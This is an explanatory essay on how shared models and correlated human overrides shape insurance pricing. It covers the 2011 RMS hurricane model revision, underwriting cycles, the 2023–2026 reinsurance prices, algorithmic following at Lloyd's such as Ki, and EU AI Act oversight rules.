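In February 2011 RMS released version 11 of its American hurricane model, which used new claims data and simulated strong winds reaching farther inland. Estimated losses for insurers' portfolios typically rose by 20% to 100%, with the largest increases in places such as Texas, according to Insurance Journal's *P/C Insurers Cautious About Adopting New RMS Hurricane Model* (2011). The 1-in-100-year loss for the whole industry rose by about half, according to the RMS executive Nakada (2011) in *The impact of RMS v11 on ILS*.

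This time people's adjustments differed. Before the release, the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter reported in GC Capital Ideas' *2011 Reinsurance Renewal Rates* (2011) that reinsurers' approaches depended on what they insured and what they had already added to their prices. A later Guy Carpenter presentation (2012) described growing variation in reinsurers' quotes from April to July 2011. Version 11 was not the only cause, because earthquakes and other disasters that year also gave reinsurers reasons to differ.

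In May, insurers told Insurance Journal that they were still testing the model or doubted it. XL Insurance had run its portfolio through several models and saw no effect. Michael Kerner of Zurich said his company insured essentially the same buildings as the day before, and only the estimate had changed. His remark shows that he did not accept the new figure automatically, though the figure could still be right, since an old model can understate the risk of the same buildings.

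Earlier overrides probably reduced the effect of the new version. Nakada explains that many insurers had already added loadings to the previous version's losses because they thought its loss estimates were too low. Suppose the old version gave a loss of $10 million and an underwriter added 40%. If version 11 gives $14 million, she can drop the loading and keep her price. An insurer that had followed the old version exactly would need to raise its estimate by 40%.

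Investors in catastrophe bonds made a similar correction. These bonds pay a high return, but investors lose money if a specified disaster occurs. The usual yearly return above a safe investment had been about 5% plus twice the expected loss, or 7% for a bond with an expected loss of 1%. If version 11 doubled the expected loss to 2%, the old rule would give 9%. But bonds kept trading at their old prices, so the market's rule had in effect become 5% plus the expected loss, which still gives 7%. Nakada infers that investors trusted the models to rank bonds but used something else to decide how much return they needed overall.

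The effect on reinsurance prices is less clear. An executive at Munich Re's American business told PropertyCasualty360 that rates for large American property contracts rose by more than 10% in June and July, partly because of version 11. Aon Benfield, a broker that represents buyers, reported in its *Reinsurance Market Outlook* (2011) that prices for American risks were flat or slightly lower in the second quarter. PropertyCasualty360's *RMS Version 11.0 Impact on Jan. 1 Renewal Rates* (2012) reported that the model had mattered less by the January 2012 renewals than many people expected.

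Rating agencies again pushed companies towards the same figure, though less firmly than in 2005. Standard & Poor's put 17 catastrophe bonds on watch for a downgrade and downgraded 11. It mostly reviewed bonds that RMS had originally modelled, so two identical bonds could have different ratings. A.M. Best warned in January that it would give insurers no grace period, but by May RMS described A.M. Best's approach as measured and more concerned with insurers' plans than with the new number. Kerner said that Zurich could not ignore version 11 because the agencies might use it, which can give an insurer a reason to follow a model it does not believe.

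Regulators mainly asked questions about version 11. Florida's commission had to review it before insurers could use it to set rates (PropertyCasualty360, 2011). Louisiana's insurance commissioner and his actuaries questioned RMS closely about the increase (Louisiana Property and Casualty Insurance Commission minutes, 2011). Lloyd's later used version 11 as the worked example in *Validation of External Cat Models*, its guidance on checking an outside model.

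Both revisions raised the estimated losses, so a general dislike of high numbers cannot explain why insurers adopted one in advance and held back on the other. In 2005 insurers had just suffered enormous hurricane losses, and higher estimates supported higher prices. In 2011 reinsurers had plenty of capital, and anyone who raised prices alone could lose business. People seem to have examined the model harder when its result was inconvenient, which fits biased error search. But they may also have learned from the disputed five-year forecast, or had good reasons to doubt version 11.

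Insurers' records could help decide between these explanations. If underwriters were using real knowledge, those who departed furthest from version 11 should have had unusual portfolios or better claims data, and their estimates should have matched later losses more closely. If they were protecting their prices, the size of the adjustment should depend more on competition than on the buildings they insured. Under either explanation, the variety of adjustments in 2011 gave some protection against a flaw in version 11, because insurers had not all acted on its estimates at once.

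### Shared AI tools and junior underwriters

AI tools could add another common source of error before the catastrophe model runs. Insurance Day's *AI model homogenisation 'could create systemic risk'* reports fears that insurers' prices will become too uniform because a few underlying models power most AI tools. In the article, George Marcotte of the consultancy Accenture warns that correlation building unnoticed across the market could turn one bad action into a market-wide event.

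Suppose ten insurers use three different catastrophe models but the same AI tool to summarise building surveys. A survey lists a new roof on a garage, and the tool records it as a new roof on the main building. All three models then predict too little wind damage. A fourth model using the same summary would also underestimate the damage, but an underwriter who read the survey could find the mistake.

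Some senior underwriters worry that their junior colleagues won't learn to do this. *Garbage in, garbage out* (Urosevic, 2025) reports the opinions of two executives at an event in Toronto, rather than measurements of skill. Kate Della Mora of CFC Underwriting worried about early-career staff relying too much on AI and said they might lack the experience to spot its errors. Frederic Ling of Liberty Mutual feared that a junior underwriter could present an AI's answer so convincingly that managers and clients would miss how little analysis lay behind it.

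But Ling also described spending several days early in his career extracting facts from a bank's accounts by hand without learning to judge the risk. When his manager asked what he thought of it, he had no idea. If AI saves a junior underwriter those days, she might learn faster than he did by spending them questioning the risk, but she probably won't if she spends them processing more policies.

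Insurers could test this by putting known mistakes into some of the AI summaries used for training, then recording who finds them. Repeating the test each year would show whether junior underwriters were improving, and comparing results between insurers would show whether their underwriters all missed the same mistakes.

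## Insurance price cycles: shared and delayed human corrections

Prices for property and liability insurance often fall for several years and then rise steeply. The cheap period, when cover is easy to buy, is called a soft market, and the expensive period, when insurers offer less cover, is called a hard market. A revised catastrophe model can move many insurers' prices at once, but prices also swing when the models stay the same, because underwriters discount in the same years and raise prices together after losses. Economists disagree about how much of the cycle comes from late corrections, a shortage of capital after disasters, or chance.

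### From the technical price to the price charged

Insurers usually set prices in two steps. Actuaries estimate the cost from past claims, and underwriters then adjust the result to suit the competition (Owadally, Wright and Zhou, 2015, *An Agent-Based Model of the Automobile Insurance Market*). The house in the earlier example had a technical price of $1,500, made up of $900 for expected losses, $300 for costs and $300 for the insurer's return. A 10% discount on the price halves that return, and a 20% discount removes it.

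In this second step, underwriters override the model's price, and competition pushes every insurer's override in the same direction. Suppose ten insurers each cover 1,000 such houses, and nine of them cut the price to $1,300. The tenth insurer's expected return is $60,000 if it stays at $1,500 and loses 80% of its customers, and $100,000 if it matches the others. It would have been $300,000 if nobody had discounted. The tenth underwriter can match her rivals without believing that the risk has fallen, so this is price competition rather than herding.

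Underpricing can take years to show. If the $900 of expected losses comes entirely from rare storms, a policy sold for $1,100, $100 below cost, still makes $800 in a year without a storm. An insurer that raised its price before its rivals did would lose customers. After a disaster, rivals want to raise their prices too, so an underwriter who has long thought prices were too low can act on her view.

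Feldblum (1990), in *Underwriting Cycles and Business Strategies*, rejects explanations that make insurance professionals look incompetent. He argues that loyal customers make high returns seem possible, but rivals can enter easily and their prices are hard to monitor, so prices keep oscillating. Harrington and Danzon (1994) propose that weak insurers start cutting prices because they have little to lose, and that stronger ones follow to keep their customers.

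Owadally and colleagues simulated a car insurance market, with settings based on British data, in which misjudged mark-ups were enough to cause price cycles without disasters, interest rate changes or capital shortages. When random claims raised several insurers' prices, most customers stayed at first, so underwriters concluded that customers cared little about price and increased their mark-ups. Customers eventually left for cheaper insurers. Underwriters then cut prices too far and kept them below the fair level for a long time.

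If a policy costs $1,200 to provide and a 1% price increase would lose 5% of customers, the most profitable price is $1,500. An underwriter who thinks the increase would lose only 4% charges $1,600, which is $100 too high. The simulation shows that such mistakes can produce a price cycle, but not how much of the actual insurance cycle they explain.

### How delay turns a correction into a cycle

A simple illustration shows why a late correction can be worse than a slow one. Let e(t) be the market's average pricing error in year t, as a percentage of the right price, so that −10 means 10% too cheap. Insurers learn each year's error a year late and correct a proportion g of it:

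e(t+1) = e(t) − g·e(t−1).

The table starts with a market that was priced correctly until a price war made it 10% too cheap. In both columns, insurers correct 80% of the error they know about.

| Year | Error with a one-year delay | Error without the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10.0% | −10.0% |
| 2 | −10.0% | −2.0% |
| 3 | −2.0% | −0.4% |
| 4 | +6.0% | −0.1% |
| 5 | +7.6% | 0.0% |
| 6 | +2.8% | 0.0% |
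| 7 | −3.3% | 0.0% |
| 8 | −5.5% | 0.0% |

By year 3 the price is nearly right, but the latest figures are from year 2 and still show it as 10% too low. Insurers therefore add another 8 percentage points, and the price ends up 6% too high.

To find when this happens, try a solution of the form e(t) = λᵗ. The equation becomes λ² − λ + g = 0, so

λ = (1 ± √(1 − 4g)) / 2.

If g is above 0.25, the number under the square root is negative and the error oscillates. A full cycle lasts 2π / arccos(1/(2√g)) years, which is about 6.4 years when g is 0.8. Each year the size of the swings changes by a factor of √g, so they grow without limit if g is above 1. Without the delay, the equation is e(t+1) = (1 − g)·e(t). At g = 0.8 the error then shrinks by four fifths each year and never changes sign.

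With the delay and g = 0.8, each full swing is about half the size of the one before, so the cycle needs new shocks to continue. The insurers also have to be in step, because if they were at different points in their own cycles, their errors would largely cancel out in the market average. A disaster or price war that affects all of them at once puts them in step, even if none watches the others.

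Insurers know what they charge, which weakens this illustration. An insurer that raised its price last year could account for that increase when it interprets older results, and the oscillation would mostly disappear. The equation therefore describes insurers that forget their recent corrections, or that can't see how far prices across the market have already moved.

### Mistaken forecasts or late accounts?

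Emilio Venezian argued in 1985 that insurers' forecasting method causes price cycles. According to a summary by the insurer Generali, he held that using three years of claims to project costs up to two years ahead produces cycles of about six years. For example, suppose claims are normally 100 a year, one bad year brings 110, and an insurer forecasts two years ahead by drawing a straight line through the last three years' claims.

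| Position of the bad year | Last three years | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Latest | 100, 100, 110 | 118.3 |
| Middle | 100, 110, 100 | 103.3 |
| Earliest | 110, 100, 100 | 88.3 |

The bad year makes the forecast 18% too high and then, two years later, 12% too low, although expected claims never changed. In this account, the error is already in the technical price before any underwriter adjusts it. If many insurers apply the same method to similar claims, an underwriter who ignores the false trend makes the market steadier. Owadally and colleagues instead attribute the error to the underwriter's adjustment, in which case removing the underwriter's discretion might help.

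Cummins and Outreville proposed in 1987 that cycles could appear even if insurers made the best possible use of their information. Leng and Venezian (2003), in *Underwriting Profits*, explain that profits would follow no cycle if there were no delays. If the current year's results are not yet available when insurers set next year's prices, one year's profit becomes correlated with the next. Accounting spreads the effect further, because a one-year policy sold in July earns half its premium in the following calendar year. Waiting for regulators to approve new prices adds to the lag.

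The illustration above combines the late information from Cummins and Outreville with the excessive correction from Venezian, but it is not the same as either theory. With g = 0.8, it gives last year's error a weight of 1 and the previous year's a weight of −0.8. These are close to the 0.90 and −0.77 that Cummins and Outreville estimated from American data, which imply a cycle of 6.1 years. The similarity does not test the illustration's explanation, because other causes can produce the same pattern.

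Leng and Venezian found that the reporting theory fitted the data poorly. The theory predicts cycles of six to eight years, but 10 of the 19 measured cycles they collected fell outside that range. It also implies that profits more than two years apart should be uncorrelated, but they were correlated. Venezian was testing a rival to his own explanation, but others can repeat these checks.

### When capital is scarce

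The main rival explanation attributes price cycles to changes in insurers' capital rather than to forecasting mistakes. Suppose insurers must hold $1 of capital for every $10 of cover, and a disaster reduces the industry's capital from $100 billion to $85 billion. The most cover they can offer falls from $1,000 billion to $850 billion, so the price rises until some customers buy less. High profits and new investors then rebuild the capital, and the price falls again. The standard references for this theory are Winter (1994), *The Dynamics of Competitive Insurance Markets*, and Gron (1994), *Capacity Constraints and Cycles in Property-Casualty Insurance Markets*.

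Gron points out that if reporting delays alone caused the price cycles, insurers' margins would have no systematic relationship with their capital, whereas if capital is the constraint, margins should be high when capital is low. Her second paper, Gron (1994), *Evidence of Capacity Constraints in Insurance Markets*, supported the capital theory with industry data from 1949 to 1990.

Under this theory, an underwriter raises her price after a hurricane because her company's capital has become more valuable and the return included in the technical price should rise, not because she is panicking or copying others. Software that accounted for the company's capital position would also raise the price, so removing people from the process would leave much of the hard market in place.

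The theory is less convincing about soft markets. Owadally and colleagues note that it does not easily explain why prices stay below cost for years. Scarce capital also need not produce regular cycles. In the model in *The Dynamics of Insurance Prices* (2016), prices reverse direction unevenly and do not follow true cycles.

### Cycles that may be statistical artefacts

Boyer, Jacquier and Van Norden (2012), in *Are Underwriting Cycles Real and Forecastable?*, doubt that the data show a cycle. Most studies estimate this year's profitability from that of the previous two years, then calculate a cycle length from the weights on those two years. But weights picked at random from all the pairs that keep profitability stable imply a cycle two thirds of the time, so a study can easily find a cycle in data that contain none.

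Boyer and Owadally (2015), in *Underwriting Apophenia and Cryptids*, collected 194 results from earlier research and found cycles in 66% of them, almost exactly the proportion expected from random weights. They had enough detail to test 98 of the results properly, and only 21 passed. Many of the original studies also covered short periods; Cummins and Outreville, for example, had 23 years of data, less than four six-year cycles.

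The two-thirds benchmark is debatable because it depends on which random weights are allowed. In nearly all the published estimates, a good year tends to follow a good year. Boyer and Owadally acknowledge that random weights have only a one-third chance of producing both this persistence and a cycle, which would make 66% look like evidence for cycles. They reply that nobody disputes the persistence. Their test of the 98 results is stronger evidence than this comparison, though a result that fails the test does not prove that there is no cycle.

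Boyer and Owadally dispute the claim that insurance's good and bad periods are regular enough to predict with this method. They do not deny that such periods occur. Underwriters could still misprice together after a random shock, but a forecast that the market will turn in six years deserves little trust.

### Property reinsurance from 2023 to 2026

Property reinsurance prices changed sharply in January 2023, when many contracts came up for renewal on the same day. The usual measure of price is the rate on line, the premium as a percentage of the cover. A premium of $1 million for $10 million of cover is a rate on line of 10%.

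The broker Howden (2023) reported average increases of 37% for property catastrophe reinsurance and 50% for retrocession, the cover that reinsurers buy for themselves. Guy Carpenter's index rose by 27.5%, according to Gallin (2023). The two brokers' figures may differ partly because Howden allows for changes in risk and Guy Carpenter's index does not. Suppose an insurer agrees to bear more of each loss, which cuts the reinsurer's expected loss from $500,000 to $400,000, while the premium rises from $1 million to $1.1 million. The rate on line rises by 10%, but the premium per dollar of expected loss rises by 37.5%.

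Reinsurers had several shared reasons to charge more. Their capital had fallen by 15.7% to $355 billion during 2022, according to Howden's figures in Insurance Journal (2023). Artemis, a news service on catastrophe risk, reported that Hurricane Ian had also tied up much of the money behind retrocession, the reinsurance that reinsurers buy. Some reinsurers therefore had to quote prices before they knew how much of a loss they would bear themselves.

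Investors may also have herded somewhat. Guy Carpenter reported that they held back in the autumn, partly to see what would happen in January, and moved more freely in December once the size of the price correction was clearer. They may have been learning from other people's decisions, as in a cascade, but investors who only wanted a better price would have waited too.

Prices moved by different amounts. Retrocession increases ranged from 20% to 90%, while prices for liability and similar cover in London rose by only 5%. Howden's *The Great Realignment* (2023) describes a market of "line specific, mini-cycles", so a single average can exaggerate how closely underwriters agreed.

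Prices peaked in 2024 and then fell at an increasing rate. Dyson (2025, 2026) gives the January figures for both years, and Artemis' *Guy Carpenter Global Property Catastrophe Rate-On-Line Index* covers the later renewals.

| Renewals | Guy Carpenter's index | Howden's figure |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | +27.5% | +37% |
| January 2025 | −6.6% | −8% |
| January 2026 | −12% | −14.7% |
| 2026, including mid-year | −16% | – |

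A third broker, Gallagher Re, put the January 2026 fall at 15%. In July it reported price cuts of 20% to 25% or more for North American catastrophe cover (Evans, 2026, *Appetite for reinsurance brings moment for creativity. NA cat rates 20-25%+ down*). Ordinary property insurance also became cheaper, and the broker Marsh recorded worldwide falls of 12% in the second quarter of 2026 and 10% in the third (Willard, 2026, *Global property insurance rates fall 10% in Q3'26 as terms improve*).

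The capital theory fits this episode well. Reinsurers earned a return on equity of 21.9% in 2023 and 16.4% in 2024, and expected 17.6% for 2025, according to Carrier Management (2025). AM Best's *Best's Market Segment Report* projected record capacity at the start of 2026, with about $540 billion of traditional capital and $120 billion from catastrophe bonds and similar investments. Guy Carpenter's *July 1, 2026 reinsurance renewals* (2026) attributes the falling prices to low losses and plentiful capacity.

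But prices were also slow to fall. They rose again in 2024, after a very profitable year, and did not fall at a January renewal until 2025. Underwriters may have been slow to accept that prices were high enough, much as some banks were slow to release their overlays. New capital may also have taken that long to arrive. Price indices are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

Despite the falls, prices may still have been at or above the technical price in mid-2026. Guy Carpenter's index was 23% below its peak but still almost 32% above its 2017 low. According to NewsBreak's *Property cat rate declines ‘show no signs of slowing’*, a Hannover Re executive said that catastrophe prices were approaching technically adequate levels after two years of cuts. This suggests that they had been higher than necessary. He expected at least as much softening in January 2027. If prices then fall below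 what reinsurers' models recommend, records of the model's price and the price charged would show how many underwriters had overridden the model, but brokers' averages would not.

### Would faster pricing shorten the cycle?

Algorithmic pricing could shorten the time between discovering an error and changing the price. Suppose half the insurers in the earlier illustration correct the market's error immediately and the other half correct it a year late, with g still at 0.8. The equation becomes

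e(t+1) = 0.6·e(t) − 0.4·e(t−1).

Each full swing is then 7% of the size of the one before, instead of about half. Some variety in speed is enough to weaken the cycle considerably, even though half the market is still late.

Software cannot make claims arrive or settle faster. A liability claim may take years to settle, and a wrong price for cover against a rare storm may look right for decades. Changing prices more often without detecting errors sooner can make the swings worse. Suppose a price has long been 10% too low, and each month software corrects a fifth of the error from a year earlier. For the first year that error is always 10%, so the software adds 2 percentage points a month and the price ends the year 14% too high.

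If the information is k periods late, the swings grow when each period's correction exceeds 2·sin(π/(4k + 2)). That limit is 100% for the annual illustration but only about 13% for monthly corrections with a year's delay. A person approving each monthly increase could prevent the problem by allowing for the error that earlier increases had already corrected. Software programmed to make the same allowance could also prevent it.

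Faster pricing could also make insurers' prices move together more closely. If their systems track one another's quotes, a discount that used to spread over a year might spread in a week, and so might the later recovery in prices. Staggering renewal dates would spread out the decisions, but would also let later underwriters see and copy earlier prices. The market could therefore have both shorter cycles and more closely correlated errors. Which effect would matter more depends on whether the systems respond mainly to their own insurer's claims or to rivals' prices.

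No study seems to have followed comparable insurers with automated and human pricing through a full cycle. Car insurance would be a good place to start, because most claims arrive quickly and insurers can change their quotes often. Researchers would need to know when each insurer received new claims data, what price its system proposed and what it charged. They could then compare insurers that automated early with those that automated later, and measure how fast each adjusted its prices after an unexpected rise in repair costs. That would take a year or two, whereas observing several full cycles could take decades.

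## Lloyd's of London: algorithms that follow a human underwriter

At Lloyd's of London, insurers openly accept prices set by a competitor. Lloyd's is a marketplace of more than a hundred syndicates, each of which insures risks with its own capital. When a risk is too large for one syndicate, a lead underwriter sets the price and terms, and followers at other syndicates each take a percentage of the risk. Some syndicates now follow by algorithm. The software can respond within seconds, but a person at another firm usually still sets the price, so the main human judgement happens before the algorithm runs.

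### Following before algorithms

Suppose a manufacturer wants $100 million of cover for its factories. Its broker takes a summary of the risk, called a slip, to an underwriter who knows the industry. She negotiates the exclusions, asks for a premium of $1 million and takes 30% of the risk. Her syndicate will receive $300,000 and pay 30% of any claim. The broker then offers the other 70% to followers. A follower that takes a 10% share, or line, will receive $100,000 and pay 10% of any claim.

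The practice of following a lead underwriter is older than computers. Lloyd's Market Association's *Lead and Follow in the Lloyd's and London Market* (2026) quotes James Barnes, a broker who observed in 1810 that underwriters would follow someone whose judgement they trusted. When Lloyd's was a coffee house in the seventeenth century, retired merchants acted as lead underwriters for voyages along their old trading routes. The followers knew less about those routes and relied on the merchants' prices.

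Followers also rely on the leader after a loss. Under the Lloyd's Market Association's guidance, *CLAR Best Practice 2024* (2026), most of the leader's decisions on shared claims bind the followers, and a follower that wants to act differently should ask Lloyd's for permission.

Everyone interviewed for the Lloyd's Market Association rejected "blind follow", in which followers leave the whole risk assessment to the leader. But followers that mainly provide extra capacity may check a risk only lightly if they trust the leader. Most insurers judge leaders by reputation and market gossip instead of structured criteria.

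An underwriter is herding if she thinks a price is too low but signs because a respected leader has signed. If she never formed a view, she has no information of her own to set aside, but her signature still adds none. A slip with eight signatures may therefore contain only one independent judgement, as in an information cascade.

### How Ki decides how much to take

Brit, a Lloyd's insurer, launched Ki in late 2020 with Google Cloud and help from University College London. Ki only follows a human underwriter, and it works in four steps.

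1. Ki selects classes of business and nominates syndicates that it is willing to follow. At the launch, according to Computer Weekly's *Google-powered algorithm set to modernise insurance brokering*, it planned to follow several leaders, including Brit.
2. A broker with an eligible syndicate on the slip logs in and enters details of the risk.
3. The algorithm calculates the size of the line. Lloyd's explained around the time of the launch that it considers factors such as location as well as price.
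4. The broker receives an offer, in as little as 10 seconds according to Ki (2024).

Brit describes Ki as covering 31 classes of business and promises an instant line "every time" a risk meets the eligibility rule. If so, the algorithm would respond to an unattractive risk mainly by offering a smaller line rather than refusing it. Ki's public descriptions don't give a typical line size or explain when a member of staff would review an offer. People clearly have influence by choosing leaders, classes and settings, but it is unclear how often they intervene in a single risk.

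The eligibility rule also allows Ki to follow Brit when Brit is itself following another insurer. According to Brit, Ki can offer a line when Brit is on the slip "in a lead or follow capacity". If Brit's underwriter has made her own assessment, Ki benefits from a second human opinion. If she signed because she trusted the leader, both lines depend on the leader's judgement.

Other insurers now offer capacity through the same platform. Tokio Marine Kiln became the fifth partner in April 2026, joining Beazley, QBE, Aspen and Travelers (Insurance Journal, *Digital Lloyd's Syndicate Ki Expands Follow Capacity*, 2026). Ki managed $1.11 billion of premium in 2025, including more than $200 million for partners. Partners can choose different classes and limits, which adds some variety, but a fault in the shared software could affect all six syndicates at once.

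### When the leader charges 10% too little

The factory's $1 million premium might consist of $650,000 for expected claims, $250,000 for costs and $100,000 for the insurers' return. If the leader mistakenly quotes $900,000 and seven followers each take 10% without checking, the followers together receive $630,000 instead of $700,000. The leader, with the remaining 30%, receives $30,000 less than it should. The combined shortfall of $100,000 equals the insurers' entire expected return.

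Now suppose each follower first estimates the right premium independently. The estimates are normally distributed with a mean of $1 million and a standard deviation of $100,000, and a follower declines if her estimate is more than $50,000 above the quote. The table compares this check with two weaker checks and with no check.

| Followers' check | Share who decline | Followers the broker must approach, on average, to find seven |
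|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7 |
| Independent estimate | 69% | 23 |
| Estimate moved halfway towards the leader's quote | 50% | 14 |
| Estimate from a model that is also 10% too low | 31% | 10 |

Independent checks make the slip much harder to fill, but a broker who can approach enough followers will still fill it at $900,000. The seven who sign are those whose estimates were too low, and the mistake still costs them $70,000 in total. Checking protects the followers who decline, but it raises the price only if the broker runs out of willing followers and has to go back to the leader, which is less likely in a soft market.

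In the last row, the followers use the same flawed catastrophe model as the leader. They decline only as often as they would if the price were right, so a broker might notice nothing unusual.

An algorithm that compares the price with its own estimate could do some of this checking. If it cut its line from 10% to 5% because the quote looked too low, the broker would have to find the other 5% elsewhere. But an algorithm that mainly checks for a trusted name on the slip would behave more like the followers in the first row.

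### Facilities that take a share of everything

In a broker facility, insurers agree in advance to take a share of any of a broker's business that meets certain conditions, which leaves them less to decide about each risk. People do most of the work at the start, when the facility's leader sets the line size, chooses whose prices to accept and excludes unsuitable business. Afterwards, the leader deals with unusual risks, audits the facility and decides when to withdraw, according to the Lloyd's Market Association.

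A planned syndicate called Cortina applies a similar idea to reinsurance. According to Proskauer's *Lloyd's Sets The Guardrails For Broker-Originated Reinsurance Structures* (2026), the broker Aon will supply the business and funds managed by Blackstone will provide the capital. For participating clients, Cortina will take 3% of each eligible property catastrophe treaty (a reinsurance contract that covers a whole portfolio) and 5% of other eligible treaties. It still needs final approval from Lloyd's to start in January 2027.

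Unlike Ki's variable line, a fixed share does not shrink when a treaty looks underpriced. But with a 5% line, Cortina bears only $5,000 of the shortfall if a leader charges $100,000 too little. The risk to the market depends on the total share of each contract that goes to automatic followers, which can't be inferred from the size of any one facility.

Facilities also have to avoid anti-selection, in which they receive a worse mix of business than the broker's other insurers. For example, a broker might place 100 risks with equal premiums, half of them good, with expected claims of 50% of premium, and half poor, with expected claims of 80%. A facility that takes the same share of every risk can expect a loss ratio (claims as a percentage of premium) of 65%. If it receives every poor risk but only 20 of the good ones, its expected loss ratio is about 71%, even if prices across the 100 risks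 were right on average.

Lloyd's published rules for structures like Cortina in October 2026. Proskauer explains that an insurer buying reinsurance must offer the structure all or none of its eligible business with the broker. Lead reinsurers must provide at least 25% of the capacity, and at first no broker can place more than 10% of its treaty portfolio in such structures. The firm managing the syndicate must also be able to challenge the broker's assumptions, and a company aligned with it must provide at least 19.99% of the capital. These rules put human judgement into the design and monitoring of the portfolio and give the people responsible a stake in the result.

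Followers can also form a consortium, contracting with a leader to underwrite on their behalf. Consortia's share of Lloyd's premium rose from 3% in 2017 to 7% in 2024, according to the Lloyd's Market Association. Leaders usually charge followers a fee, which could weaken the leader's reason to price carefully. In the factory example, a 5% fee on the followers' $630,000 would give the leader $31,500. That is more than the $30,000 the mistake cost her, before subtracting the expense of running the consortium.

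### Human and algorithmic followers compared

| | Human follower | Algorithmic follower |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Can take days | Can take seconds |
| Cost | Often repeats the leader's work | Low for each extra risk once the system exists |
| Declining a risk | Can refuse for any reason, but may defer to a trusted leader | Follows its rules, and may have promised a line on every eligible risk |
| Portfolio limits | May depend on reports from colleagues | Can update totals before every offer |

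Speed helps brokers, but it also leaves less time to catch a mistake before others follow it. If a lead underwriter notices an hour after signing that she misread a building survey, the human followers may not have signed yet, but an algorithm might have committed capital within a minute.

The Lloyd's Market Association found that traditional followers have costs similar to leaders' costs, so the savings could be large. Some brokers expect followers to pass on the savings by accepting less than the leader's price. If the followers in the factory example gave a further 5% discount, they would receive $598,500. Automation would have to save them $31,500 to offset the discount, and they would still bear the $70,000 cost of the leader's mistake.

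The algorithm's clearest advantage is probably in enforcing portfolio limits. Suppose a syndicate will insure at most $200 million of property on one stretch of coast and already has $198 million. Software can immediately reduce a $5 million offer to $2 million, whereas two underwriters working separately might each offer $5 million. But the limit works only if the records are accurate. The PRA, which supervises insurers as well as banks, found in its reviews that several London insurers needed better data to track their exposure.

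### What Lloyd's and the PRA have said

Lloyd's supports new ways of following but has warned insurers not to chase volume. In *2025 Q4 Market Messages* (2025), it predicted that "pure follow market models will struggle" as facilities grow, and described its oversight of facilities that cover several classes as "deliberate and measured". Rachel Turk, its chief of market performance, told InsuranceAsia News in *On a knife-edge, but not a soft market* that she broadly favoured broker-led facilities. According to Argenta, which advises investors at Lloyd's, the market's managers also wanted each facility to match the syndicate's stated appetite for risk and its controls.

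The PRA was more concerned about weak pricing. Truran and Khan (2026), in *Insurance Supervision*, told insurers' chief executives that competition was putting pressure on prices and policy terms, and that boards had to maintain underwriting discipline. Some insurers assumed better future results than their past performance justified, which the PRA had raised in earlier letters. Truran and Khan expected more delegated underwriting, in which an insurer lets someone else accept risks for it. They wanted firms to monitor these arrangements closely and plan how to leave unprofitable ones. They do not mention algorithmic followers, but the Lloyd's Market Association classes consortia, broker facilities and algorithmic follow facilities as delegated authority.

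The market's results do not yet show obvious damage. The combined ratio is claims and expenses as a percentage of premium, so a ratio below 100% means an underwriting profit. The annual figures below come from Lloyd's (2026) and the half-year figures from its September results.

| Period | Gross premium | Combined ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | £55.5 billion | 86.9% |
| 2025 | £57.9 billion | 87.6% |
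| First half of 2025 | £32.5 billion | 92.5% |
| First half of 2026 | £34.7 billion | 90.8% |

For 2026, syndicates planned £67.4 billion of premium, with a combined ratio of 91.2% after reinsurance. They forecast £5.1 billion of premium, about 7.6% of the planned total, for teams that take shares of whole portfolios. Market-wide ratios combine the results of leaders, followers, people and algorithms, so they don't show how each group performs. A good year is also weak evidence that cover against rare disasters is priced correctly.

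No public data seem to measure how correlated followers' losses are, or how much of that comes from following the same leaders. Two syndicates on the same slip will lose money in the same disaster even if the price was right. To separate bad luck from a shared pricing mistake, researchers would need each follower's own estimate and its reasons for accepting or declining. They could also check whether leaders' prices fell after Ki nominated them, relative to the prices of similar leaders it had not nominated. A fall would suggest that guaranteed followers had weakened the leaders' discipline, provided that competition had not also pushed their prices down.

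### Why it can make sense to rely on one expert

Following the lead underwriter can give clients a more accurate price than a committee of less knowledgeable underwriters would. Suppose the leader's estimate of the right premium has a standard error of 5%, while each of seven followers has a standard error of 15%. If all eight errors are independent, the simple average of the estimates also has a standard error of 5%, so the seven extra assessments would have cost money without improving on the leader's estimate. If the followers' errors correlated with each other at 0.3, the standard error of the average would rise to 8.3%.

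The followers' opinions could still help if they carried less weight. If all the errors were independent, giving the leader 56% of the weight and splitting the rest equally among the followers would reduce the standard error to 3.75%. That improvement may not justify paying seven teams to repeat the work, especially on a small risk. The Lloyd's Market Association also notes that expertise matters particularly in fields such as nuclear insurance, where there are few past claims. An algorithm trained on those claims would have little data, so it might do best to follow an engineer's judgement.

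But the lead underwriter is not always an expert. Insurers surveyed by the Lloyd's Market Association reported leading an average of 43% of their premium, and the association thinks they had little influence on the terms in much of this business. If a syndicate is an excellent leader for energy but an ordinary one for property, an algorithm that follows it in both classes would still treat its prices as equally reliable. Followers could reduce this problem by choosing leaders separately for each class and checking their past results.

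The number of leaders also matters, and 65% of those surveyed expected it to fall over the next five to ten years. Some interviewees thought a competitive market needed 10 to 15 leaders in each specialised class, while several brokers thought 3 to 5 would usually be enough. If leaders have equal shares of the business and their pricing errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 10%, the average error across the class has a standard deviation of 2.9% with 12 leaders and 5% with four. Adding followers who accept those leaders' prices would not change either figure.

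## Rules that require human oversight

European and American rules increasingly require people to oversee the software used for lending, insurance and trading. Most of these rules apply to one firm at a time. They can make a firm's overseers better informed and better able to step in, but hardly any address whether overseers at other firms will do the same thing at the same time. Financial supervisors have begun to consider tools that address this, including joint stress tests and limits on dependence on a single model.

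### Credit and insurance

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its main duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. These include assessing whether a person is creditworthy (except when the AI is used to detect fraud), and assessing risk and setting prices for a person's life or health insurance. The list, which the EU reviews every year, does not include loans to companies, car and home insurance, reinsurance, or trading. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) confirms that trading is not on the list in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026).

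Article 14 of the Act requires developers to build high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively during use, according to the text in INNOQ's *Article 14*. Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, reject or reverse it, and stop the system. The text reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal adds that they must stay aware of automation bias. A bank or insurer that uses the system must assign oversight to people with enough training and authority.

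These duties do not yet apply to lenders or insurers. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

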